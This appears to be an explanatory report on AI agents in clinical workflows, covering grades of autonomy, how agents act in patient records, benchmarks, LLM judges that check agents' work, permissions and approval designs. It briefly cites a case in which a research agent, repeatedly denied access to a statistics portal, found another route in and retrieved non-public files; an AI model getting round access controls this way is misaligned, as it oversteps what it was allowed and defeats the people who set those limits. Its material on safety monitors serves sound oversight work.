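# AI Agents in Clinical Workflows: What Can Be Delegated with Physician Approval and What Must Stay with People

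## What clinical AI agents do and what physician approval means

A clinical AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to plan and carry out several steps with tools. For example, it can search a patient's record or prepare an order. Hospitals and medical practices use these agents to draft visit notes, suggest billing codes, reply to patients' messages, make follow-up calls and prepare prescriptions. Usually the output has no effect until a clinician approves it. At the approval step, the clinician accepts, edits or rejects the output, and the decision is recorded under the clinician's name.

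### The work around the visit

These tasks come from the part of a physician's work that patients rarely see. After a consultation, the physician writes a note, and someone translates the diagnosis and services into the standard codes that insurers use for payment. Test results need to be read and often need a reply, and patients send messages through an online portal. Drugs, scans and referrals each need an order, and in the United States some also need the insurer's consent beforehand, known as prior authorisation.

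Nearly all of this passes through the electronic health record, the system that holds a patient's notes, results, orders and messages. *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024*, from the US federal health-technology office (ONC), reports that these records are now ubiquitous in American acute care hospitals. Once a physician signs an order in the record, a pharmacy or laboratory starts work on it.

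Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues (2024), in *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, used logs from 200,081 US physicians between November 2021 and April 2022 to measure time spent in the electronic health record. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, the average physician spent 5.8 hours actively working in the record. Notes took 2.3 of those hours, reading the chart 1.1, and orders and the inbox 0.8 each; other functions, such as scheduling, took the rest. About 42% of the total fell outside clinic hours. Averages by specialty ranged from 2.5 hours for anaesthesiologists to 8.4 for infectious disease physicians. Time was not counted after five seconds without a keystroke or mouse movement, so the figures probably miss some of the time physicians spend reading and thinking.

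*Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home* (Berg, 2025) reports on an American Medical Association (AMA) survey with nearly 18,000 responses. Physicians in 2024 worked 57.8 hours a week, including 27.2 on direct patient care, 13 on orders, documentation, test results and referrals, and 7.3 on administration such as insurance forms and meetings. The evidence from outside the United States is thinner. *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* followed 71 specialists at a hospital in Edmonton, Canada, for three years. They spent roughly 24 to 40 minutes a day on the electronic health record in their own evenings, and this time rose over the study period.

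At the institution described in *Surprisingly Helpful*, primary care faculty estimated before the pandemic that they handled 390 inbox tasks a week in about 20 hours, or about three minutes a task. This workload makes delegation appealing, but it also makes approval difficult, because a physician with three minutes for a message has little time to check an agent's reply.

### Answering, drafting and acting

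A tool that only answers questions leaves any action to the person who asked. Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* describes a Mayo Clinic cardiologist who asked ChatGPT for published cases of a defibrillator implantation soon after heart surgery. The references looked realistic, but a colleague searched for them and found that none existed. Nothing had happened to the patient, because ChatGPT had only given the cardiologist an answer.

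A drafting tool produces a text, such as a note, a letter or a reply to a patient, and then stops. An agent goes on to further steps. An interviewee's example in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. Ordering a wheelchair involves nurses, doctors, administrators and a series of forms, along with checks on insurance cover, available equipment and the discharge plan. A drafting tool can fill in one of the forms, while an agent would have to follow the order through several systems and detect when a step had stalled.

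Writers disagree about what "agentic" means. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, call a system that performs a specific task an "AI agent" and reserve "agentic AI" for networks of agents that pursue a larger goal together. They also note that the literature has no uniform terminology. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States in late 2025 and found that the meaning varied with the speaker's job. Developers spoke of planning, memory and tool use, while people closer to the clinic meant something like "automating a workflow with concrete steps". One interviewee said most current products are not agentic because they do only one task. The trade press uses the term even more loosely. Wicklund (2025), in *AI Can Diagnose, Prescribe, and Decide.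 Is it Time to Replace Clinicians?*, lists note transcription among the main uses of agentic AI, although a tool that only records a visit and drafts the note takes no action. The disagreement matters most when counting agents, as the adoption surveys below try to do.

### Five grades of authority

What a hospital permits the software to do says more than the label. The permission comes in five grades.

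| Grade | What the software does | What the clinician does | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informs | Gives facts or a recommendation | Decides and carries out every step | Nothing happens |
| 2. Drafts | Writes a text | Accepts, edits or rejects it | The draft has no effect |
| 3. Prepares an action | Sets up an order or a change of treatment | Signs, changes or cancels it | The action waits |
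| 4. Acts unless vetoed | Carries out the action within agreed limits | Can stop or reverse it | The action goes ahead |
| 5. Acts alone | Carries out the action without review | Has to discover it before contesting it | The action goes ahead |

Seattle Children's Hospital uses a tool of the first grade. According to Wicklund, a physician there types in a child's symptoms, and the software searches the hospital's own treatment pathways and proposes a test, then later a drug and a dose for the child's weight. The physician reviews the advice and remains responsible for every decision. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago uses a tool of the second grade in radiology. The software analyses an X-ray and writes the report, which the radiologist checks. Mint reports that the head of emergency radiology used to need as little as 75 seconds per report and now needs about 45.

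The typical example at the third grade is a pended order, which is complete in the record but does not take effect until an authorised person signs it. Device settings can be handled the same way. A person interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues described an assistant that works out settings for deep brain stimulation, a treatment that sends current through electrodes in the brain. The assistant cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician reviews the settings before they change.

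The clearest examples of the two highest grades come from the autonomy scale in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US non-profit that assesses health technology. Under supervised autonomy, software tells patients to change the dose of their blood pressure drug according to an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only when a reading crosses a safety threshold. Under full autonomy, the software starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician watching. PHTI calls that level hypothetical and notes that no product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works without oversight, though a pilot of automated prescription renewals in Utah comes close.

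The largest step between grades is from the third to the fourth, where the default changes from waiting for the physician's approval to going ahead unless the physician intervenes. If a busy physician overlooks a pended order at the third grade, treatment is delayed, but if they overlook an alert at the fourth, treatment goes ahead as if they had consented. Ranisch and Salloch use the common terms for these arrangements, in which a human "in the loop" takes part in the decision and a human "on the loop" supervises. Only the first arrangement is approval in the sense used above.

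A product's label may not show whether a physician must approve its output. CPT, the AMA code set that US physicians use to report their services, has an appendix that classifies medical AI as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. The autonomous category has three levels: at Level I, a physician must act before the software's conclusion has any effect; at Level II, the software starts the treatment and gives the physician an opportunity to override it; at Level III, the physician has to take the initiative to contest it. A Level I product therefore counts as autonomous but still needs a physician's sign-off. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that a 2026 revision sharpened the definitions and kept the basic structure.

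Software can have a high grade of autonomy and still do routine tasks. The guide *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives examples of software that routes messages to a triage queue or flags results for follow-up without approval at each step. Most clinicians would not call either a medical decision, but a message about chest pain will still wait if it is sent to the wrong queue. *Emory's AI chief ready for agents*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes software at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta that reminds patients after discharge to collect their medicines and monitors the home blood pressure readings of patients at risk. If a reading is out of range, the software escalates the case to a person. The product therefore has different grades for different steps, because it contacts patients automatically but leaves the response to a dangerous reading to a person.

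### Delegation to staff and delegation to software

Physicians have long handed parts of this work to other people. In two of Berg's US examples, a neurology practice at Northwell Health brought in a clinical pharmacist to take on some of the neurologists' tasks, and Sutter Health trained the medical assistants who chaperone appointments to take the notes as well. An AI agent can seem like another member of such a team.

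Nurses and residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) differ from software in ways that affect how much the physician has to check. The physician knows roughly what their training covered. They hold a licence or permit that a regulator can withdraw, and they answer for their own carelessness, even where the supervising physician answers too. With software, most of that responsibility stays with the physician. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues note that clinicians remain legally and ethically responsible for the outcome whether or not AI assisted them. One of their interviewees said this was why a surgeon distrusted such tools: "they are on the hook".

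After a month on the ward with a resident, a senior doctor also knows where that resident is weak and gives more or less freedom accordingly. Physicians have less basis for judging software this way. A professor of medicine told the same researchers about repeatedly asking a multi-agent system how many clinical trials a particular patient was eligible for. Sometimes the answer was four, and sometimes it was none. A vendor can also replace the underlying model, and what physicians have learned about the system may then no longer apply.

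A junior nurse who is unsure is trained and professionally obliged to ask for help. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite earlier tests in which high-performing language models frequently overstated their confidence or failed to refer an uncertain case to a clinician. Emory's blood pressure software escalates when a reading falls outside a range its designers set, but it is much harder to set a threshold for uncertainty about a vague symptom.

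The comparison does not entirely favour people. Medical assistants in most US states work without a licence, and the physician signs for the notes they take, which is close to the second grade of authority. Participants in a November 2025 PHTI workshop also felt strongly that agents should be compared with the care patients actually get. Nearly half of US adults have high blood pressure, and only one in four of those has it under control, so for many the alternative to software that adjusts a dose is that nobody adjusts it. That is a serious argument for trying the higher grades where care is scarce, but it does not resolve the lack of accountability. The workshop raised "AI licensure" as an idea that regulators should explore.

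### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Health systems have used agents at scale mainly for administrative work. In early 2026, Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, told the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review that one agent had sorted more than 150,000 internal IT incidents in five months, saving an estimated 20,000 staff hours. It said another had resolved about 35,000 employee questions to the personnel department, and that agents in its call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. Nobody outside Intermountain appears to have checked these figures.

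Executives were more cautious about patient care. Northwestern Medicine's vice president of information services said that in high-stakes clinical work "we're still in the first inning". Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona was using agents for calls after discharge and for testing before surgery, but was not yet extending them beyond those departments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*, the research firm KLAS found in 2025 that investment went mainly to documentation support, coding automation and administrative tasks, while uses that could affect patients were typically still in early stages because of concerns about safety and liability. In interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, nearly every participant said that deployed systems need continuing human oversight,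 and one put current autonomy at "0%". The 20 participants, some of whom the researchers found through other participants, cannot represent a whole health service, but their account fits what the hospitals report about themselves.

Surveys of agent adoption disagree so widely that no single figure deserves much trust:

- Microsoft and the Health Management Academy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI*, found 43% of US provider executives piloting or testing agents and 3% with agents in live workflows. A third had no plans to explore them within one to two years.
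- McKinsey reports that 19% of respondents' organisations had implemented agentic AI and that just 1% had no plans for it.
- Deloitte found that 61% were building or implementing it, as Becker's Hospital Review's *85% of healthcare leaders plan to boost agentic AI investment* relates.

The figures differ partly because the surveys covered different groups. McKinsey included insurers and technology companies, and half of Deloitte's 100 executives worked for health plans. Wording also matters, since "building" includes projects not yet used with patients or staff. The rest of the difference probably arises because there is no settled definition of an agent. The 3% in live workflows is the most relevant figure for what agents do in hospitals now, though Microsoft sells such products and the survey dates from the beginning of the year.

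Broader and more independent counts exist for AI in general. ONC reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within the electronic health record in 2024, for example to estimate a patient's risk of readmission. In a national survey of 2,174 hospitals the same year, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% used generative AI in the record and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 75% of health systems have at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an AMA survey in which 81% of physicians used AI. A health system with a single application counts towards the 75%, so the figure doesn't measure how widely its staff use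 AI.

Hospitals' checks on AI products have lagged behind their use. In August 2026, the Pittsburgh health system UPMC and KLAS published a survey of more than two dozen health-system leaders. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports significant gaps in how these leaders' organisations validate AI products and measure success. Some hospitals set stricter rules for agents than for other software. At Emory, proposals that involve agentic behaviour or autonomy towards patients go to a higher level of review, while clinical departments can decide on more routine tools themselves. In *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy* (Bruce, 2026), published on 20 October, technology chiefs from Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere explained which uses of AI they were still keeping out of their hospitals.

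## How an agent works inside the patient record

Suppose a hospital doctor asks an agent to prepare a heart-failure patient's discharge and arrange follow-up. The agent has to find the patient, read the chart, decide what the discharge requires, write a summary, set up prescriptions and an appointment, and present the result to the doctor. A language model chooses each step. An ordinary program, called the orchestrator, passes the model's requests to the electronic health record and returns the responses, which the model uses to choose the next step. The cycle ends when the model signals that the task is finished or when it reaches a step limit.

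*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) divides this cycle into planning, action, reflection and memory. In reflection, the agent checks for missing or conflicting data, and memory keeps earlier findings available for later steps. The paper's clinical examples are illustrations, as is the discharge request, but experiments on simulated records show where each step can fail.

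The agents in most of these experiments reach the record through a data interface instead of the screens that doctors use. The interface follows FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health information. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes that most commercial record vendors support it. FHIR divides a chart into typed units called resources. An Observation holds a laboratory result or a vital sign, a Condition holds a diagnosis, a MedicationRequest holds a drug order, and a ServiceRequest holds an order for a test or a referral. Software reads resources with a GET request and creates them with a POST request. For the heart-failure patient, a GET might fetch the potassium results from the past 24 hours, and a POST might contain a prescription with the patient's number, the drug's code, the dose and the route.

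### Finding the patient and reading the chart

The agent's first task is to match the request to a patient. If it picks the wrong one, it can endanger two people even if every later step is correct, because one gets someone else's prescription and the other gets none. Under US hospital safety rules, staff must use at least two identifiers, such as name and date of birth, and an agent can follow the same rule.

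The agent then retrieves the chart one query at a time and never sees the whole record (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026, *PhysicianBench*). If it requests the heart-failure patient's blood results but not the daily weights, it will miss fluid building up before discharge. In the *PhysicianBench* tests, most retrieval failures occurred because the agent never made the necessary query. Models also misreported what was in the chart. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, stated that a patient was not taking a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the chart listed one.

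The record itself may lack a drug that another hospital started, and its latest potassium result may date from before a change in the diuretic, the drug that removes excess fluid. A careful request for a test result therefore includes a time limit. In one MedAgentBench task, the agent must look for a magnesium result from the past 24 hours and return a set value if there is none, so that it doesn't report an old result as current.

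### Planning, and errors that carry forward

Once it has the chart, the agent breaks the discharge into smaller tasks: compare the drugs taken before and during the stay, check kidney function and potassium, write the summary, order a blood test for the following week, and book the clinic visit. If the plan omits a task, the omission is hard to notice later because the output doesn't show that anything is missing.

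A mistaken early interpretation can do more damage than a missed task. *RealICU* (2026), a test on intensive-care data, found that agents stuck too firmly to their first reading of a case and ignored later evidence, partly because they relied on a store of their own earlier insights. When the researchers removed this store, one model's score for recommending the right action among its first five suggestions rose from 0.526 to 0.601. The agents also tended to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the full treatment before ruling out reasons against it. In the discharge example, an agent that attributes breathlessness to heart failure on the first day may keep that explanation in the summary even after a scan shows pneumonia.

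### Calling tools and writing the draft

Each job in the plan becomes one or more calls to the record. According to *Cura 1T* (2026), a developer's report on a healthcare model, the untrained version's main weakness was writing to the record. It often identified the right action but produced an order that the server rejected because a field was missing, a code was wrong or the contents did not match the request. A rejected order does little harm if the agent notices and tries again, but an order with a valid code for the wrong drug is more dangerous because the server is likely to accept it.

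The draft can also contradict the agent's own actions. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the most common failure at the action stage was an order that the agent described correctly in its note but never created. If this happened with the heart-failure patient, the summary would report a cardiology appointment that did not exist, and the family doctor would have no reason to book one. Most failures in the written documents came from errors at earlier steps.

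### How well an agent's work can be checked by software

Before the doctor sees the draft, software can check it in two ways. Fixed rules test, for example, whether every order carries the right patient number. A second language model, called a judge, reads the agent's steps and looks for errors. Ghafouri (2026) compared the two methods in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* The experiment used 193 correct runs on a simulated record and 416 copies of them, each with one planted error. Six openly available models judged all the runs without being told which were faulty.

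Judges that saw only the agent's final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They did much better when they also saw the agent's requests and the record's responses. Adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall gain and made the judges worse at spotting misreported values. The table shows the share of planted errors that each method caught when the judges had all of this material.

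| Planted error | Fixed rules | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as placed but never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
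| All errors | 71% | 87% |

The two methods miss different things, and together they caught 97%. Misreported values remained the hardest to catch. In nine of 40 sampled runs that judges had passed as safe, the explanation noted that the reported value contradicted the record. Medical training did not guarantee a better judge. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

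These figures come from single errors planted in short tasks, and no clinician reviewed the severity ratings. False alarms would also make up a larger share of warnings in practice, where most runs are correct. Ghafouri calculates that if one run in a hundred contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be real. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) found a similar problem with a checker that could stop an agent's actions, as two out of three blocks were unnecessary. A doctor who has to clear that many false warnings loses some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

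### Staging the result and writing it back

Output that passes the checks waits in the record as an unsigned summary, a set of pended orders and a proposed appointment. The hospital's design of the approval step determines what the doctor sees and signs. The chart keeps changing while these drafts wait, so the software needs to check for new results before it writes anything back. If a high potassium result arrives before the doctor signs, a potassium prescription that was right in the morning is wrong by the afternoon.

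An order can also fail to reach the record after the doctor approves it. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, sent orders from test runs to a real record server and found that some had gone to an address the server would reject. The agent had already received a success message for these orders, because the test environment confirms any order in a readable format. In a hospital, the agent would have to read the order back from the record to make sure it exists.

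### Tests on simulated records

MedAgentBench is the best-known test of these skills. Jiang and colleagues at Stanford built it from 300 tasks written by two internal medicine physicians. The tasks include finding a patient's number, averaging blood glucose over a day, recording a blood pressure, ordering an overdue test, making a referral and prescribing potassium according to a dosing rule. The simulated record holds about 785,000 entries from 100 real patients, with identities removed and dates shifted. An agent can call nine functions and has at most eight rounds per task. Half the tasks only require reading, and the test compares the answers with reference solutions. The other half can require a change to the record, and fixed rules check the contents of the order. Each agent gets one attempt per task, since a single wrong action can harm a patient.

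The first results, from early 2025, are now outdated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 69.67% overall, scoring 85% on reading tasks and 54% on tasks that change the record. Some failures were due to format, such as answering in a full sentence where the test expected a number.

Scores have risen steeply since then. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 reached 91% on a second version of the test environment, which kept the same simulated record but gave agents new instructions, worked examples, a memory and simpler tools. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the memory adds instructions after each failure so that the agent can learn from it. This helps on a test with ten recurring task types but may help less on a ward. In 2026, *Cura 1T* reported 94.0% for its released model and 93.7% for the strongest general model in its comparison. A version trained only for this skill reached 97.3%, up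 from 84.7% before training. The developers also corrected a fault in their test set-up during this work, so training may not explain the whole gain, and nobody else appears to have confirmed the figures.

A MedAgentBench score above 90% is weak evidence that an agent can handle a whole discharge, because most of the tasks take a few steps and the original test never sends the agent's orders to the record server. The scoring can also pass an agent that reaches the correct result unsafely. When Ghafouri deleted a required laboratory check from 38 runs, the original scoring passed all 38.

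PhysicianBench comes closer to a doctor's work. Liu and colleagues adapted 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care physician had asked a specialist for written advice. The tasks cover 21 specialties and take 27 calls to the record on average. The agent has to gather data across visits, reach a clinical judgement, place orders and write the note. Its orders change the simulated record, and the test checks the result. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks, which contain 670 checkpoints in total.

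GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of the tasks in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, and the best open-source model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 19%. Averaged across the models, about half of failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning. The two leading models rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. They more often left out a dose detail, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. A task counts as complete only if the agent gets all of it right, so some of the failed drafts would still have been useful to a physician who noticed the gap and knew what to add. Models released since this test in May 2026 may well score higher. The test leaves out discharge summaries and other inpatient work, which are listed as future additions.

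Agents are also inconsistent. GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three attempts in only 28% of PhysicianBench tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave agents 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each, with identical inputs, to see what changed between attempts. One small model, at a setting that allows more random variation, placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them it placed an order on some runs and none on others, and in 28 it changed a code, a dose or the substance to be measured. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark recorded the same failing result every time, so the score hid the variation. Another small model, at a setting that allows little random variation, varied in 3 of 20 tasks. Both models are far weaker than the leading ones, so these rates do not apply to hospital products. The experiment does show why a hospital can learn little from one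 successful demonstration about how an agent will handle the next patient.

Other tests cover parts of the discharge that these leave out. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) has 2,931 questions from clinicians, including some for which the record holds no relevant data. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) describes FHIR-AgentEval, which includes appointment management and checks the state of the server afterwards. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) notes that tests are generally moving from single questions to long workflows, but are still scored mainly on correct answers and completed tasks.

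Better benchmarks will not show whether agents help patients. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) argues that a strong result in a simulated workflow supports claims only about the simulated cases, and that claims about time saved, workload and patient safety need studies with real staff. Such studies are scarce. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 557 studies and found that most of the evidence came from benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small expert panels.

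### Limits on what an agent can do

The simulated record in MedAgentBench has no security controls and no proper logging, so its scores also don't measure whether an agent stays within its authority. A hospital has to build limits on that authority into the systems around the agent.

Permissions come first. To prepare the discharge, the agent needs to read one patient's chart and create drafts, but it does not need to sign a prescription or open another patient's chart. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* that access should end when the task does, and that permission to prepare an insurance request should not include permission to submit it. A list of allowed tools further limits what the agent can do. For instance, MedAgentBench has nine functions, of which six search, three create, and none delete.

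The record system has to enforce these limits itself, because the model may not follow a written instruction. Brinsa cites a June 2026 case in which an Australian government statistics portal repeatedly denied access to an OpenAI research agent, which then found another way in and retrieved files that were not public. However, even well-enforced permissions cannot check clinical content. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* reports an episode in which an agent with permissions as its only safeguard completed a task without asking for a clarification it needed, and classes this as a high-severity error. With rules and an AI checker added, the system blocked the error.

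The agent also needs its own account. If it works under a doctor's login, it has all the doctor's permissions, and the record may not show which of the two did what. With a separate account, the hospital can give the agent narrower permissions and switch it off without locking out the doctor. The audit log should list each request, call to the record and reply, along with the model version and the name of the person who approved the result. Dinc and Ardic add that the log should also include the agent's checks on its own performance, and that an agent should not change its own behaviour outside an agreed update policy.

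When each statement in a draft links to its source, a reviewer can check the statement quickly, and software can check the links too. In the radiology tests, for example, an agent tried to record the follow-up of a growing lung nodule as completed, although the latest report recommended a biopsy. The safeguards stopped it because it had cited an examination for the wrong statement and quoted a passage that the source did not contain. When the agent tried again, the AI checker detected the conflict with the biopsy recommendation. Links are less useful for catching omissions, because a missing fact leaves no statement to link.

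The last safeguard is the ability to undo changes. FHIR lets software mark an entry as made in error while keeping it visible in the history. A hospital can also cancel a wrong prescription before the pharmacy fills it, but correcting the record cannot take back a tablet the patient has swallowed or a message the patient has read. The case for requiring approval is therefore stronger when a step is harder to reverse. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list error recovery among the needs that grow with agentic systems, along with bounded permissions, auditability and escalation to people.

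### The note-taker at an Ontario hospital

In a privacy breach at a Canadian hospital, software gained access that nobody at the hospital had granted. The fullest account is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). The letter does not name the hospital and relies on what the hospital reported.

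A physician left the hospital in June 2023, but the organiser of its hepatology rounds, online meetings in which doctors discussed patients with liver disease, did not remove him from the invitation list. The invitations went to his personal email address, contrary to hospital policy. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool, on his own device. The tool had access to his personal calendar, and on 23 September it found the meeting link, joined the rounds and recorded them, although he was not there. It then emailed the people on the invitation, including him, a summary and access to the transcript, which contained the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients.

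The hospital learned of the recording from that email. It cancelled the tool's invitation and asked all 65 people on the list to delete the message. 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario found that the hospital, as the custodian of the information, should have made the request itself. The Commissioner also recommended that the hospital audit how it removes access when staff leave and use a virtual lobby where the host admits each participant manually.

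Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, treats the tool as the physician's agent, which went to the meeting in his place. The tool was simple, and there is no sign that it planned anything beyond joining, transcribing and sending. But nobody had to approve any of those steps, which puts it at the highest of the five grades of authority even though its task was only to take notes. The calendar, the invitation and the account all worked as designed, so a hospital that watches only for break-ins would have missed it. DWW's *New guidance released on use of AI scribes by health information custodians* reports that the regulator published broader guidance on AI scribes in January 2026.

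### Unapproved agents and borrowed logins

Unapproved software appears to be common in American hospitals as well. In September 2026, Imprivata, which sells identity and access systems, published a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders. Brinsa reports that 72% said their organisations at least occasionally deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. The figure covers all AI tools and counts organisations, so it is not the share of agents that lack approval.

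Many of the agents hospitals know about have no identity of their own. In the same survey, 35% of organisations ran agents under a clinician's delegated identity, 46% combined this with separate service accounts, and only 16% used service accounts alone. Even so, 86% were fairly confident that they could fully control what their agents did.

Imprivata has a product to sell and does not explain in its report how it recruited the respondents. It also found agents in production at 28% of organisations, far above the 3% in the Microsoft survey, so its survey probably has the same counting problems as the other adoption surveys. Where a chief AI officer was in charge of AI strategy, 73% of organisations reported unapproved deployments, compared with 44% where the head of information security was in charge. Imprivata suggests that the difference may arise because dedicated AI leaders find more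 of the unapproved deployments that already exist.

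## How the approval step is designed

The hospital has to decide how the doctor approves the heart-failure patient's summary, prescriptions and appointment once the agent has prepared them. The doctor could open each item, sign them all together, or be notified only if something looks wrong. This choice determines how much the doctor reads before the agent's work takes effect, and what happens if the doctor doesn't respond.

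### Forms of approval

| Form | What the reviewer sees | What a click commits the reviewer to | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item by item | One draft or order, with the material behind it | That item | The item waits |
| In batches | A list, often with one line per item | Every item left on the list | The whole list waits |
| Sampling afterwards | A selection of finished work | A verdict on work that has already taken effect | Errors in the sample stay undiscovered |
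| Exceptions only | The cases that the system has flagged | The flagged case | The flagged case waits, and the rest has already gone ahead |
| Veto within a set time | Notice of a planned action and a deadline | Stopping the action | The action goes ahead |

Item-by-item approval gives the reviewer the best chance to check the work but takes the most time. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at K Health, a virtual clinic. A chatbot interviews the patient and proposes diagnoses and treatments, and a physician must explicitly review each prescription or bill before it goes out.

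Batch approval suits repetitive work that the agent usually gets right. Suppose an agent prepares 30 repeat prescriptions overnight and lists them with one line each. The physician can then sign all 30 with one click, including any they only skimmed. A safer version lets the physician remove single items and leaves some prescriptions off the list, such as those for a drug whose dose depends on a recent kidney test.

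A hospital can estimate how well an agent performs overall by sampling its messages, but this catches few individual errors, and the rest will already have reached patients. If 20 of 1,000 messages contain a serious error and a nurse reads 50 at random, she will find one on average, with more than a one-in-three chance of finding none.

Exceptions-only review depends on how well the system picks the exceptions. Vedadi and colleagues give the example of ASHABot, a chatbot in India for community health workers who have had only a few weeks of training. When it can't answer a question, it sends the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. But if it gives a wrong answer instead, no nurse-midwife sees the question.

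*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a veto with a deadline in 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee, although the software was a rule-based scoring system and not an AI agent. Every Sunday, the software searched the records for patients with advanced lung cancer or certain digestive cancers who might benefit from palliative care, which relieves symptoms alongside treatment of the disease. In seven of the clinics, the patient's clinician then received a message with the reasons for a referral. Clinicians could decline the referral by replying, and were asked to explain why if they did. If the clinician did not decline within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit.

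The clinicians let the referral go ahead for 265 of 296 patients. Within 12 weeks, 44% of patients completed a palliative care visit, compared with 8% in the clinics that left referral to the clinician. Among patients who died, 6.5% had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in the other clinics. Survivors' reported quality of life did not improve.

The default raised referrals fivefold, but we can't tell from the trial how many of the 265 referrals a clinician had actually considered, because some clinicians who didn't reply may never have opened the message. This mattered little in the trial, because research staff had checked each chart beforehand and patients could still decline a visit. Only 166 of the 265 agreed to one. An agent that changed drug doses whenever a clinician didn't object would lack both safeguards.

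*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how doctors supervise Mo, the medical chatbot of the French health insurer Alan. Mo answers patients immediately, and a general practitioner must review each message within 15 minutes. The doctor chooses one of four ratings, the lowest of which hides the message from the patient and requires the doctor to take over the conversation. Once Mo has finished, the doctor reads the whole exchange and writes to the patient to confirm or add to the advice. Over three weeks in autumn 2024, Mo handled 298 complete conversations. The doctors rated 95% of them good or excellent and none as dangerous overall, but these were the same doctors who supervised the chats, and Alan ran the study itself. Under this design, a patient may read a wrong answer and act on it before the doctor reviews it. That risk may be tolerable for general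 advice, but Alan switched Mo off in psychological emergencies, where a few minutes could matter.

### Deciding which cases need a person

The simplest method is for the hospital to set a fixed level of review for each kind of task, based on the harm an error could do. Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho (2025), in *From chat to act*, describe a range from full autonomy in well-defined tasks to explicit human approval for critical actions. In their example, a patient arrives with suspected giant-cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. An agent retrieves the latest blood test, searches the record for reasons to avoid steroids and reserves an ultrasound slot without asking anyone.

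Those steps are easy to reverse, since the clinic can release the slot if the suspicion is wrong. But the riskiest steps are not always the hardest to reverse. A wrong potassium order could kill a patient, but it has no effect while it waits for a signature. A mildly misleading message to a patient is less dangerous, but it can't be undone once it is sent. A hospital that sorts tasks only by how serious they sound will tend to be too lax about messages.

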